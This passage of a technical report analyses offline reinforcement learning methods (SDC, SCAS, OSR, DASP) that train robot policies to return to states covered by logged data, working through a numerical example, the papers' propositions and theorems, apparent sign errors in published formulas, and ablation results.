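Other work on learning through models points to the same weakness. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares true and model-based policy gradients in a small linear system with a deliberately wrong model, and stresses that the sign of the gradient matters most for improving a policy. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) tested a training objective that also penalizes errors in the model's derivatives, using derivatives estimated from neighbouring data points. Learning on Walker2d was faster, but searching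 for neighbours greatly increased the computation needed for training. An offline method could use this objective, since the neighbours come from stored data. It would not help with the made-up log, however, because neighbouring points there show the same fixed relation between state and action.

*Leveraging Forward Model Prediction Error for Learning Control* (2020) studies a problem very similar to SDC's, in which a controller learns through a forward model to reach a desired next state. One remedy it describes subtracts the model's observed prediction error, so that the loss depends on the state the system actually reached. The gradient still passes through the model, so an inaccurate model still biases the result. The remedy also requires running the system, which offline training does not allow.

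A policy trained through a model also tends to learn actions that exploit the model's errors. *Imagined Value Gradients* (2019) describes this as a well-known problem that makes policies overly optimistic, and counters it with a KL penalty that limits how far the policy can move. In SDC, the policy could similarly learn an action for which M wrongly predicts a return to states in the data. The return term would then be small during training, but the action would not take the agent back to those states in the real environment.

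SDC's ensemble offers some protection against prediction errors. If the four predicted states come from different networks, disagreement among the networks spreads out the predictions and raises the MMD, which steers the policy toward actions on which the networks agree. This protection fails when the networks are all wrong in the same way, as they could be on the made-up log, where resampling the data would not reveal the effect of the action.

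## Returning to high-value states instead of any logged state (SCAS)

If most of the logged states are poor, SDC trains the policy to return to poor states. Mao and colleagues designed SCAS to steer the agent toward the better logged states instead.

The medium-replay logs include any falls from early in training, along with the states just before them. If the early policies fell often, the logs contain many such states. A policy that matches the logs' next states could therefore return a pushed robot to a logged state just before a fall. Jiang and colleagues add in the DASP paper that matching the behaviour policy's transitions may limit how well an agent generalizes.

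### Weighting the next states by value

Let N(s′|s) be the distribution of next states that the log contains after state s. In the running example, N gives 1.5 and 2.5 a probability of one half each. SCAS replaces it with

N\*(s′|s) = exp(α·V(s′)) · N(s′|s) / Z(s),

where V(s′) is the expected return from s′ under the current policy. Z(s) is the sum of the numerator over all next states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant α (unrelated to the α in CQL) sets how much value counts. At α = 0, N\* is the same as N, and as α grows, N\* concentrates on the best next state in the log.

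Because the formula multiplies by N, a next state that never followed s in the log gets no probability, however high the critic's estimate for it. The logged frequencies also affect which next state is likelier. Suppose the behaviour policy went to 1.5 nine times in ten and to 2.5 otherwise, and V(2.5) is higher than V(1.5) by 2. Then 2.5 is the likelier target only when α is above about 1.1.

SCAS needs no extra network for V. It feeds the policy's own action to the critic, so V(s) = Q(s, π(s)).

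### From a divergence to a squared error

SCAS trains the policy so that the next state from ŝ, as a forward model M predicts it, follows N\*. The measure of mismatch is the KL divergence

KL(N\*‖M) = Σ N\*(s′|s)·log N\*(s′|s) − Σ N\*(s′|s)·log M(s′|ŝ, π(ŝ)).

Training holds V fixed here, so the first sum does not depend on the policy's action at ŝ and drops out. The policy then has to maximize Σ N\*·log M, and substituting the definition of N\* gives

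(1/Z(s)) · E[ exp(α·V(s′)) · log M(s′|ŝ, π(ŝ)) ],

where E is the average over the next states that the log contains after s. Training can therefore use the logged pairs (s, s′) directly, and SCAS has no need for SDC's second model, the CVAE that generates target states.

Z(s) remains awkward, because computing it requires all the next states that can follow s. Mao and colleagues replace it with exp(α·V(s)), so each logged transition gets the weight

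w = exp( α·(V(s′) − V(s)) ).

The SCAS paper replaces the exact normalizer Z(s) with exp(α·V(s)), arguing that a factor depending only on s does not affect the development of the method and is there for computational stability. This is right if the policy can choose its action at each state separately, but in practice the replacement matters more. In a log of continuous measurements, almost every state appears once, with a single next state. The exact Z(s) is then exp(α·V(s′)), so every such transition gets a weight of 1. With exp(α·V(s)) instead, transitions to better states get larger weights than transitions to worse ones. For example, if higher states are better, a step from 2.00 to 2.5 gets a larger weight than a step from 2.01 to 1.5. A smooth policy has to choose nearly the same action at 2.00 and 2.01, and the step to 2.5 has more influence on that choice.

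SCAS's weight resembles the one in advantage-weighted regression, an older method that copies logged actions and gives more weight to those that did better than the policy's usual action. The older method's weight includes the action's immediate reward, whereas SCAS's compares only the values of the two states. Suppose the step to 1.5 earns a one-time reward of 5, the step to 2.5 earns nothing, and the two states have values of 1 and 3 respectively. With γ = 0.99, the step to 1.5 is worth 5.99 and the step to 2.5 only 2.97, yet SCAS gives more weight to the step to 2.5. Leaving out the reward probably matters little for a robot that earns a similar reward at every step.

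The last change turns the logarithm into a distance. Mao and colleagues use a forward model that outputs a single next state and a policy that outputs a single action. If the model's output is the centre of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, log M is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between the predicted and the logged next state. The policy then maximizes

J = (1 − λ) · average Q(s, π(s)) − λ · average of w·‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖².

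Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, not a multiplier that adjusts itself as in SDC.

The published formula has a plus sign in front of the second term, which would reward the policy for landing far from the logged next states. The logarithm falls as the distance grows, so the derivation requires a minus sign, and the plus is almost certainly an error in the write-up. With a plus sign, the best action at 2.3 in the example below would be −1, which lands at 1.3, about as far from 2.5 as the agent can get.

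In the published setup, α is 5 and λ is 0.25. The code also divides Q by its typical size in each batch, so that λ has a similar effect on every task, and it caps w at 50. With α = 5, a transition reaches the cap when the value rises by about 0.78.

SCAS trains the forward model for 500,000 steps, then fixes it and trains the policy for a million steps, so early policy updates don't rely on a half-trained model as they do in SDC. But the model is a single network, so SCAS can't use disagreement between networks to detect bad predictions. The policy's gradient still passes through the model, with the same risks as in SDC. Mao and colleagues found that scores rose as the model trained for longer, then levelled off.

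### The running example

Suppose that V(2.5) = 3 and V(1.5) = 1. The example and its values are invented for this report. Without weights, the best action at 2.3 minimizes the sum of the squared distances from the next state to 2.5 and 1.5. This action is −0.3, which leads to 2.0, halfway between them.

With α = 1, the two targets have weights in the ratio e³ to e¹, or 0.88 to 0.12 when scaled to add up to 1. The average target is 0.88 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 1.5 = 2.38, so the best action is about +0.08. Other values of α give:

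| α | Weights on 2.5 and 1.5 | Action at 2.3 | Lands at | Distance to nearest logged state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.30 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 and 0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 | +0.08 | 2.38 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 and 0.02 | +0.18 | 2.48 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.00 and 0.00 | +0.20 | 2.50 | 0 |

Minimizing a squared error with a single action always leads to an average of the targets, which may not be a logged state. The agent starts 0.20 from the nearest logged state, and with α = 0.5 it ends up farther away. With α = 0 it reaches the data only because the midpoint, 2.0, is in the log. With α = 5, the weight on the worse target almost vanishes, and the agent lands on the better one. So a large α improves the choice of target and also keeps the agent from landing in a gap between targets.

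The table assumes that training produces the state 2.3. With the published σ of 0.003 and no normalization, the return term would train the policy only on states within about 0.01 of 2.0.

### What the two propositions prove

Mao and colleagues support the method with two propositions about the policy that maximizes the return term. Proposition 1 assumes deterministic dynamics, meaning an action in a given state always has the same result. Under this assumption, the maximizing policy takes only actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in the same state, and its next states match N\* exactly. Proposition 2 extends the claim about actions to random dynamics, both with the exact Z(s) and with its replacement.

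State 2.0 illustrates the reasoning behind Proposition 1. The next states match N\* with α = 1 if the policy takes +0.5 with probability 0.88 and −0.5 with probability 0.12. Any probability it gives to another action, such as +0.9, goes to a next state that N\* excludes and leaves less for the ones N\* includes, so the divergence rises above zero. A term defined only on next states can therefore keep the policy away from unlogged actions.

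The argument works because each action in this system leads to a different state. If a robot is leaning on a wall, a light push and a hard push may lead to the same state, and a term that compares only next states can't distinguish the logged push from the unlogged one. Any proof of this kind has to exclude such cases.

Both propositions also assume ŝ = s, meaning there is no noise and the agent is already in a logged state, so they prove nothing about recovery. They couldn't easily be extended to it, because the log has no actions at 2.3 for the policy to stay within. Getting from 2.3 to 2.5 takes an action of +0.2, and getting to 1.5 takes −0.8, and neither appears in the log. To recover, a policy has to take actions the behaviour policy did not take, which the propositions rule out at logged states.

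Even at logged states, the propositions describe a more flexible policy than the one SCAS trains, which outputs a single action. At state 2.0 with α = 1, such a policy can't take +0.5 with probability 0.88 and −0.5 otherwise, so the squared error leads it to +0.38, which is not in the log. The difference almost vanishes at α = 5, where the action is very close to +0.5. The propositions also cover only the return term, while training trades that term off against the critic's estimate. Experiments are needed to determine whether the combination keeps the policy near logged actions.

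### Doing without CQL

SDC and OSR both rely on CQL to keep the critic's estimates from diverging. SCAS trains its four critics on the ordinary error, without CQL's penalty. To test whether the return term can prevent divergence on its own, Mao and colleagues tracked the critic's estimates during training for SCAS, SCAS without the return term (λ = 0), and SDC and OSR without CQL. To estimate the true values for comparison, they averaged the trained SCAS policy's returns over 1,000 episodes.

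On the medium and medium-expert logs for Hopper and Walker2d, the estimates of all three alternatives diverged early in training. SCAS's estimates stayed close to the measured returns.

The result makes sense given how the critic learns. Its target for a logged transition uses Q(s′, π(s′)), and s′ is usually also the starting state of the next logged transition. With such small noise, SCAS's return term acts almost exactly at s′ and trains the policy to move to the state that followed it in the log. This keeps π(s′) close to an action in the critic's training data, so the target no longer depends on the critic's estimate for an unfamiliar action.

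The comparison with λ = 0 changes nothing else, so it shows that the return term prevents the divergence. The comparisons with SDC and OSR are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues, as well as Jiang, Yao and Tan, designed their methods to work with CQL, so removing it takes away the part that handled unlogged actions. The methods also differ from SCAS in several ways. For instance, the gradient of a squared error grows with distance from the target, whereas the gradient of SDC's MMD fades far from it. The experiment doesn't show how much of SCAS's advantage comes from weighting by value. A run with α = 0 would have helped, but the comparison does not include one.

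The experiment also doesn't show whether the policy can recover from unlogged states at test time. Stable estimates are evidence about how the method handles unlogged actions during training, a problem CQL already addressed.

### How much the value weight matters

Mao and colleagues trained SCAS with α set to 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert log and the four medium and large AntMaze logs. Scores were best overall at 5. A large α was crucial on every maze, but results got worse at 10, which they attributed to a noisier training signal.

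The weight could plausibly help in the mazes because their logs contain walks between many pairs of places, so at a given spot some logged steps lead toward the test goal and others away from it. SCAS subtracts 1 from every reward in these tasks, so each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, a state n steps from the goal has a value of −100·(1 − 0.99ⁿ) if the robot walks straight there.

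At 100 steps from the goal, a step forward raises this value by about 0.37 and a step back lowers it by about as much. Suppose the log has equally many of each. With α = 0, the steps cancel out and the return term trains the robot to stay where it is. With α = 1, a forward step gets roughly twice the weight of a backward one, and the average target is about a third of a step forward. With α = 5, the ratio is about 40 to 1, and the average target is 95 percent of a step forward. The ratio shrinks with distance, and at 300 steps from the goal it is only about 1.6 to 1 for α = 5.

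These figures assume an accurate critic, but a large α magnifies the critic's errors. If the critic overestimates one next state by 0.5, the weight on that transition is 12 times too large at α = 5 and 148 times too large at α = 10, unless the cap applies. An overestimate that affects s and s′ equally cancels in V(s′) − V(s).

The study is good evidence that weighting by value works better than matching the log as it is. Mao and colleagues interpret it as support for value-aware state correction, but the maze calculation involves no unfamiliar states. The weights help the robot choose between logged steps at places the log covers, and with σ = 0.003, nearly all of the training happens at such places.

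### Training without reward maximization

The other study varied λ over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Scores were poor at λ = 0, which removes the return term, as expected from the divergence experiment. SCAS scored well over a very wide range of values between 0 and 1. Surprisingly, it still performed well on most tasks at λ = 1, which removes the term that raises Q(s, π(s)) from the policy's objective. Mao and colleagues suggest that steering toward high-value next states itself improves the policy.

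At λ = 1, reward still influences the policy because the critic learns from the logged rewards and its estimates set the weights. But the training objective no longer pushes the policy directly toward whichever action the critic rates highest, even if that action is not in the log. The policy is trained only to reproduce logged transitions, with the better ones weighted more heavily.

With little noise and an accurate forward model, the action that reproduces a logged transition is the logged action. SCAS at λ = 1 is then close to advantage-weighted regression, except that it measures errors in the next state instead of in the action. It therefore penalizes an action error that changes the robot's speed more than one that barely moves the robot.

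The return term keeps the policy near logged actions, as CQL does, and selects the better ones among them. Neither effect involves recovery, so either could raise a benchmark score even if the robot never leaves the states in the dataset.

Results from combining SCAS with other methods also fit this reading. Mao and colleagues added SCAS's return term to CQL and two other offline methods. The total score over nine running tasks rose each time, but no combination beat SCAS alone. They suspect that two safeguards against unlogged actions make a policy too cautious. If the return term mainly added a skill that the other methods lack, one might have expected the combinations to beat SCAS alone.

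The finding does not show that SCAS fails to recover. A policy that heads for good logged states from slightly displaced ones may well do the same from farther away, if the network extends the pattern. In the running example, a policy that learned to aim for 2.5 from everywhere between 1.99 and 2.01 has learned to reduce the action by 0.1 for every 0.1 increase in the state. At 2.3, that rule gives the right action, +0.2. But a network that learned to output +0.5 throughout that narrow band would be off by at most 0.01 in training, and at 2.3 it would send the agent to 2.8.

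## Learning the way back from an inverse dynamics model (OSR)

SDC and SCAS adjust the policy's action by following gradients through a forward model, so the model's errors affect the policy. OSR trains an inverse dynamics model instead of a forward model, and the policy learns to imitate the actions the inverse model predicts at perturbed states.

Jiang, Yao and Tan justify this choice by pointing out that observations in complicated settings have many dimensions, and predicting all of them is hard. A camera on a robot arm produces thousands of pixel values per frame, including shadows and background, while the arm takes only a few motor commands. An inverse model has to read the pixels but only output the commands. *Back to the Manifold* (2022), an earlier recovery method for robots that act on camera images, raises a similar concern about objectives that may need a visual forward model.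 OSR's published tests don't measure this advantage, because they all use the short state vectors of MuJoCo and AntMaze, where forward models also work.

OSR also avoids the gradient problem. The inverse model's output is a fixed target for the policy, so it doesn't matter how that output would change with the action. OSR does depend heavily on that output being accurate.

### From logged transitions to a target action

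OSR trains on the log together with its perturbed copy, in which each transition (s, a, r, s′) becomes (ŝ, a, r, s′). The copy keeps the original action a as well as the next state. Below, s̃ stands for the first state of any transition in this doubled log, whether logged or perturbed. Each training update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from the doubled log and train the inverse model to output a from s̃ and s′.
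2. Feed s̃ to the policy, which outputs a normal distribution over actions with mean μ_π and standard deviation σ_π.
3. Feed s̃ and s′ to the inverse model, which outputs a normal distribution with mean μ_I and standard deviation σ_I.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate at s̃ and to bring its distribution closer to the inverse model's.
5. Update the critics with CQL, using only the original log.

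Step 4 measures closeness with a KL divergence. For two normal distributions it has a closed form,

KL(I‖π) = log(σ_π/σ_I) + (σ_I² + (μ_I − μ_π)²) / (2σ_π²) − ½,

which OSR sums over the action's dimensions and multiplies by a fixed weight λ, set to 0.5 on every task. In this order, the divergence penalizes a policy that gives little probability to the model's answers. If the model gives two different answers at the same state, the best normal distribution has its centre between them and is wide enough to cover both.

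The published formula inverts the ratio in the first term, giving log(σ_I/σ_π). Widening the policy would then always lower the loss, so its spread would grow without limit. The paper also adds the critic's estimate to the policy's loss with a plus sign, which would train the policy to prefer bad actions. Both are almost certainly errors in the write-up.

Unlike SDC, OSR uses the critic's estimate at perturbed states too, although the critic never trains on them.

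### Whether the old action still fits

The logged action took the agent from s to s′, but it might not take the agent from ŝ to s′. The calculations below are this report's own, not the OSR paper's.

In the running example, the log contains only transitions from 2.0, and noise moves the state to 2.3. The perturbed copies label the move from 2.3 to 2.5 with the action +0.5 and the move from 2.3 to 1.5 with −0.5, but the correct actions are +0.2 and −0.8. Other draws of noise change the first state but not the labels, so a target of 2.5 always has the label +0.5 and a target of 1.5 always has −0.5. The best fit therefore ignores the first state, and at 2.3 the model predicts +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the target.

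OSR's policy trains toward both predicted actions equally often, so its average action is 0. This leaves the agent at 2.3, with the full displacement of 0.3 uncorrected. With the correct actions, the average would be −0.3 and the agent would land at 2.0.

A richer log helps, because transitions from many states teach the model how the right action depends on the starting point. Suppose the logged states lie evenly along a long stretch of the number line, and the behaviour policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ν, whatever the state. In a perturbed copy, ŝ = s + βε and s′ = s + a, so the correct action for the pair is

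c = s′ − ŝ = a − βε.

Training asks the model to recover a, but the two states reveal only c. The covariance of a and c is ν², and the variance of c is ν² + β². The model's best prediction is therefore

E[a | ŝ, s′] = ν² / (ν² + β²) · c.

With ν = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the factor is 0.74, so a model trained only on perturbed copies outputs about +0.15 for the move from 2.3 to 2.5 instead of +0.2. OSR's model also trains on the original transitions, where the label is correct, which raises the factor to about 0.88 for this move. With β = 0.003, the factor is practically 1.

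The two logs are extreme cases. If the logged states cluster around a centre with standard deviation τ, a similar calculation shows that a model trained on perturbed copies accounts for only τ²/(τ² + β²) of the displacement. This fraction is zero when τ = 0, half when τ equals the noise level β, and nearly one when τ is much larger than β. When a robot repeats one gait, noise mostly moves the state off the loop of logged states, and the log varies little in that direction, so the model accounts for the least of the displacements it most needs to correct.

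### What the policy learns from the model

Even a model that fits its training data perfectly creates a further difficulty, because the policy never sees s′. It receives only s̃, so it learns from the model's answers averaged over all the next states that accompany s̃ in the doubled log. Expanding the KL divergence gives

average of KL(I‖π) = constant − average of log π(a | s̃),

where both averages run over the doubled log and the constant doesn't depend on the policy. The equation holds if the model outputs each action as often as it occurs with that pair of states. Its right-hand side is the loss for behaviour cloning, in which a policy simply copies logged actions. With a perfectly fitted inverse model, OSR's return term is the same as behaviour cloning from noisy states.

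OSR can therefore teach a correction that cloning would not, but only if its inverse dynamics model departs from the copied labels in a helpful way. This could happen if the network learns a = s′ − s from many logged transitions and applies the same rule to ŝ, instead of memorizing which label goes with which s′. The better the network fits the perturbed copies, however, the less it can do this.

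An inverse model could instead train on the original transitions alone. *Augmenting Offline Reinforcement Learning with State-only Interactions* (2024) fits its inverse model this way, minimizing the squared error on logged transitions, but uses it to supply actions for generated sequences of states. Such a model's training labels are all correct, but it has to extrapolate to perturbed states. With only the state 2.0 in the log, it could not learn that the move from 2.3 to 2.5 takes +0.2.

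*CDSA* (2024) instead estimates the direction in which the data become denser from the agent's current state, uses the inverse model to predict which action leads that way, and adjusts the policy's action accordingly. The target then depends on the agent's current state, so the method doesn't have to reuse a label from a different state.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Jiang, Yao and Tan support OSR with a theorem that seems to contradict the example. Write P(s′|s, π) for the probability of reaching s′ from s under policy π, and πβ for the behaviour policy. Theorem 1 covers a bounded range of actions and a perturbed state ŝ close to s. It claims that the following two problems lead to the same policy:

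- minimize KL( average of I(a|ŝ, s′) over the next states s′ that follow s ‖ π(a|ŝ) )
- minimize KL( P(s′|s, πβ) ‖ P(s′|ŝ, π) )

The second problem has the same goal as SDC but uses a KL divergence instead of the MMD. If the theorem holds, copying the inverse model also makes the agent's next states from ŝ match the logged ones.

The proof assumes that P(s′|s, πβ) changes continuously with s and is positive for every pair of states. It also assumes that the trained policy gives every action at least some minimum probability, which is reasonable for a normal distribution over a bounded range but not for a policy that outputs a single action.

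The theorem concerns a different inverse model from the one that OSR trains. It defines the model by Bayes' rule,

I(a|s, s′) = πβ(a|s) · P(s′|s, a) / P(s′|s, πβ).

This formula counts only actions that can lead from ŝ to s′. For the move from 2.3 to 2.5, it gives +0.2, provided the behaviour policy might take that action at 2.3. The trained model gives +0.5 because its labels are copied.

The first assumption is also much stronger than it looks. The proof uses it to claim that the ratio of P(s′|s, πβ) to P(s′|ŝ, πβ) is within 1 ± δ for some small δ. Continuity doesn't guarantee that, since probabilities of 0.011 and 0.001 differ by only 0.01 but have a ratio of 11. If the ratio is close to 1, the behaviour policy goes to practically the same states from ŝ as from s, so it already undoes the displacement. By Bayes' rule, the first problem's target is then almost exactly πβ(a|ŝ), so OSR would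 work by copying a policy that recovers.

The assumption fails in the running example. If the behaviour policy also takes ±0.5 at 2.3, it goes to 2.8 or 1.8, and neither can be the next state after 2.0. The assumption is more plausible when the dynamics are random enough to mask a small displacement. Jiang, Yao and Tan acknowledge in their appendix that real behaviour policies may be more sensitive to disturbances than the assumption allows.

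Theorem 1 averages the inverse model's outputs over next states before taking the KL divergence, whereas training takes the divergence for each next state separately. The appendix also shows that both lead to the same best policy, because the two objectives differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy. This is correct, but the argument takes the inverse model as given, so it doesn't address the copied labels.

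### When repeating the logged action is enough

Copying the logged action does no harm if the system returns to the logged path by itself. If the running example's dynamics were s′ = 0.5·s + a, an agent that started 0.3 off a logged run and repeated the logged actions would be 0.15 off after one step and less than 0.01 off after five. A hanging lamp behaves this way, since gravity and friction bring it back to rest after a knock.

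An upright broomstick does the opposite. With s′ = 1.1·s + a, the same repetition increases a displacement of 0.3 to 0.78 after ten steps. A hopping robot that leans too far forward behaves more like the broomstick in that direction, though other parts of its motion, such as that of a strongly damped joint, may be more like the lamp.

Copying the logged actions is also enough if the behaviour policy corrected its own deviations and the log contains those corrections. Suppose the behaviour policy chose a = −0.5·(s − 2.0) at states scattered around 2.0. A clone of this policy halves every displacement. But adding noise to the states weakens the correction the clone learns. If the logged states are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the noise has the same size, the best fit to the perturbed states ŝ is a = −0.25·(ŝ − 2.0), half the original correction. OSR's published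 noise, between 0.001 and 0.005, is far too small to weaken the correction much, but it also simulates only tiny displacements.

### Moving the idea into the critic

OSR-v, a variant in the same paper, applies the idea to the critic instead of the policy. It replaces CQL's penalty with

α · ( average Q(s̃, policy's action) − average Q(s̃, inverse model's action) ),

where both averages run over the doubled log. Training lowers the estimates for actions the policy prefers and raises them for actions the inverse model proposes. The policy then just maximizes the critic's estimate at s̃, so OSR-v does without the weight λ.

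At 2.3, the penalty raises the critic's estimates for +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike OSR, OSR-v doesn't force the policy to average them, so the policy might settle on one. But the critic has learned higher values for the same wrong labels, since +0.5 leads to 2.8 and −0.5 leads to 1.8, each 0.3 from its intended target.

Jiang, Yao and Tan prove that the penalty is equivalent to CQL's on the original log (Proposition 2), because averaging the inverse model over the next states recovers the behaviour policy. The same step works on the doubled log if the model fits it perfectly, so OSR-v then amounts to CQL with noisy copies of the states and unchanged action labels.

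Their Theorem 2 makes the recovery claim for OSR-v. Under the same assumptions as Theorem 1, it claims that minimizing the penalty at ŝ is approximately equivalent to minimizing

average V(s′) after ŝ under the new policy − average V(s′) after s under the behaviour policy,

where V is again the value of a state. The critic would thus assign lower values to the states the policy reaches from ŝ and higher values to those that follow s in the log. The gap between the two problems is at most 2δ times the average value of the behaviour policy's actions at ŝ. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, that is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ for γ = 0.99. The bound is useful only if δ is tiny, which again requires the behaviour policy to go to nearly the same places from ŝ as from s.

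The critic term first appeared in *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning*, by the same three authors. Thirteen of that paper's fifteen scores on the running tasks are identical to OSR-v's, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The earlier paper criticizes SDC for ignoring the reward available at perturbed states and for adding another weight that needs tuning. In a theorem, it claims that its own penalty is approximately equivalent to the "aggressive" variant of SDC, which adds the immediate reward at ŝ.

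The two papers thus explain the same penalty differently, one with the immediate reward and one without it. The explanation with the reward is closer to what happens in training, because the policy maximizes Q at perturbed states and Q includes the immediate reward. But the critic learns rewards only from the original log, so its estimate at ŝ is an extrapolation. The theorem also treats the penalty as an earth mover's distance, the largest difference in averages over all functions with a slope of at most 1, but training does not limit the critic's slope in this way.

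The published formula for OSR-v leaves out the square on the critic's ordinary error, which would let the loss fall without limit as the estimates rise. The earlier paper's formula includes the square, so this is probably another error in the write-up. The project's code page, *OSR*, has a demo of OSR but lists the OSR-v code as still to come, so it doesn't show which formula the experiments used.

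### What the ablations support

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Jiang, Yao and Tan ran theirs on the medium-expert logs of the three running robots. The table gives their HalfCheetah scores and the average over all three robots. For both CQL and OSR, the Hopper and Walker2d scores in the ablation results are swapped compared with the main results, but this doesn't affect the averages.

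| Method | HalfCheetah | Average of three robots |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary critic only | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| ordinary critic + inverse model | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| CQL only | 62.4 | 90.7 |
| CQL + behaviour cloning | 85.7 | 100.6 |
| CQL + behaviour cloning, noisy states | 91.8 | 104.1 |
| OSR without noise | 92.3 | 104.7 |
| OSR | 94.7 | 107.4 |

The inverse model can't replace CQL, since removing CQL costs OSR about 47 points.

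OSR scores 16.7 points higher than CQL alone on average, but 14 of those points remain when the noise is zero. Training then includes no perturbed states, so those 14 points must come from keeping the policy close to logged actions. Jiang, Yao and Tan describe the inverse model as a kind of behaviour cloning that accounts for an action's consequences.

Adding noise to OSR raises the average by 2.6 points, and OSR beats cloning from noisy states by 3.3. These gains may be real, but they are small compared with a 17-point inconsistency elsewhere in the appendix. On HalfCheetah, OSR scores 92.3 without noise but 75.4 in a separate test of noise levels, with β = 0.00001 and the usual λ. Noise that small should make no practical difference.

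OSR tolerated little noise in the same test. With λ = 0.5, all three robots scored best at β = 0.001. On Hopper, raising β to 0.01 cut the score from 112.9 to 17.1, and at β = 0.1 every robot did worse than with CQL alone. The copied labels may be part of the reason, because the logged action becomes a worse label as the displacement grows. Larger noise also blurs the states the policy trains on and makes it rely on critic estimates further from the log. Training the inverse model only on the original transitions would help separate these explanations, but the ablations include no such run.

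## Returning to wherever the data are dense (DASP)

SDC, OSR and SCAS all take their targets from the states that followed s in the log. DASP lets the policy move from the perturbed state to any state where the logged data are dense. Jiang, Jiang and Tan argue that this is more flexible than requiring the agent to recover to specific states.

### The objective

DASP's return term is the average of

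log d(ŝ′),

where ŝ′ is the state that follows when the policy acts at ŝ, and d is the density of states under the behaviour policy, meaning how often it visits each region. The formal definition discounts later visits by γ, but in practice DASP fits d to the next states in the log and counts each one equally.

In the running example, suppose a density model turns each logged next state, 1.5 and 2.5, into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a width chosen for illustration). The table gives the density where each action lands, relative to the peaks:

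| Action at 2.3 | Lands at | Relative density | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 2.8 | 0.32 | −1.1 |
| +0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.61 | −0.5 |
| −0.3 | 2.0 | 0.09 | −2.4 |
| −0.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The nearest dense next state to 2.3 is 2.5, so the action is +0.2. The objective itself doesn't prefer the nearer target, because −0.8 scores just as well. Training improves the action gradually, so the result depends on where it starts. A policy that carries over +0.5 from state 2.0 moves toward +0.2, while one that carries over −0.5 moves toward −0.8. In neither case does it settle on the midpoint, 2.0, as a squared error would make it do. (The midpoint scores badly even though 2.0 is in the log, because no logged transition leads there. In a long log, nearly every state is also a next state.)

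An exact log density would also help far from the data. From 4.0 the agent can get no closer than 3.0, but landing there scores −3.1 and landing at 3.5 scores −12.5, so the policy would still learn to head back. The learned score is less dependable. In the preprint, Jiang, Jiang and Tan write that DASP's guidance degrades to a random walk at states far from the dataset, where no action leads anywhere familiar.

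### One network for prediction and density

DASP needs to predict the next state and to estimate how dense the data are there. It does both with a variational autoencoder, the kind of network SDC uses to generate its targets. The autoencoder has three parts:

- an encoder q₁(z|s′), which turns a next state into a distribution over short codes z
- an encoder q₂(z|s, a), which produces such a distribution from the state and action alone
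- a decoder P(s′|z), which turns a code back into a next state.

An ordinary variational autoencoder has only q₁ and the decoder. It rests on the inequality

log d(s′) ≥ E[log P(s′|z)] − KL(q₁(z|s′)‖P(z)),

where z is a draw from q₁ and P(z) is a standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is high when the decoder can rebuild s′ from codes that are not too unusual. Training raises this lower bound because the density itself is too hard to compute.

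DASP splits the KL penalty in two, which brings in q₂:

E[log P(s′|z)] − KL(q₂(z|s, a)‖P(z)) − KL(q₁(z|s′)‖q₂(z|s, a)).

If q₂ equals the average of q₁ over the next states that can follow s and a, the two penalties add up to the original one on average over those states. Training pushes q₂ toward q₁, so this should hold roughly for logged transitions.

Training minimizes the negative of this bound, in the form of a loss L(s, a, s′) with three parts: the squared error between the decoded state and s′, and the two KL penalties. To score an action at ŝ, DASP does the following:

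1. Feed ŝ and the action to q₂ and draw a code.
2. Decode the code into a predicted next state ŝ′.
3. Feed ŝ′ to q₁ and compute L(ŝ, a, ŝ′).
4. Clip the result at a threshold τ and use it as the action's score.

This is efficient, but two things change between training and scoring. First, nothing has trained q₂ to match q₁ at a perturbed state, and without that match the expression may no longer be a lower bound. For example, suppose the codes are one-dimensional and all three distributions have a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0 for P(z), 1 for q₂ and 2 for q₁. The two penalties then add up to 1, whereas the single penalty would be 2, so DASP would overstate the bound by 1.

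The squared error also loses its meaning during scoring. In training it compares the decoder's output with a real next state, but in scoring ŝ′ came from the same decoder, so the error mostly reflects how much the output varies from draw to draw. The score then depends mainly on the KL penalties, which can be misleading between clusters of data. Suppose q₂ gives the logged actions +0.5 and −0.5 codes centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, and gives an unlogged action halfway between them a code centred on 0 with the same spread. The KL penalty relative to P(z) is 1.63 for the logged actions and only 1.13 for the unlogged one. If q₁ interpolates in the same way, the score favours landing in the gap. A trained network may well behave better than this, but the loss doesn't rule out this failure.

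### The sign of the score

All three parts of L are zero or positive, and L is small for familiar transitions. A policy that is meant to return to dense regions should therefore make L small. In the published formulas, however, the policy maximizes

average Q(s, a) + α · average R(ŝ, a), where R(ŝ, a) = average of f_τ( L(ŝ, a, ŝ′) )

and f_τ is the clipping function. (The weight α is unrelated to the α in CQL or SCAS.) Read literally, this rewards the policy for reaching states where the data are sparse. In the running example, the best action at 2.3 would be +1, which leads to 3.3, as far from the data as the agent can get.

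The conference version adds a remark defending the formula. Jiang, Jiang and Tan argue that maximizing R is right because a lower L indicates a better density model and so a more accurate R. This confuses fitting the model with using it. A lower average loss over the log does indicate a better model, but once the model is fixed, a lower loss for one transition indicates that the transition is more familiar, and the policy should seek it out.

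The experiments almost certainly used the opposite sign. In a test of the score, the same paper reports averages of exp(R) between 0.19 and 0.64. If R were a clipped loss, it could not be negative, so exp(R) would be at least 1. The averages make sense if R is −L, and they are higher for the actions that should score well.

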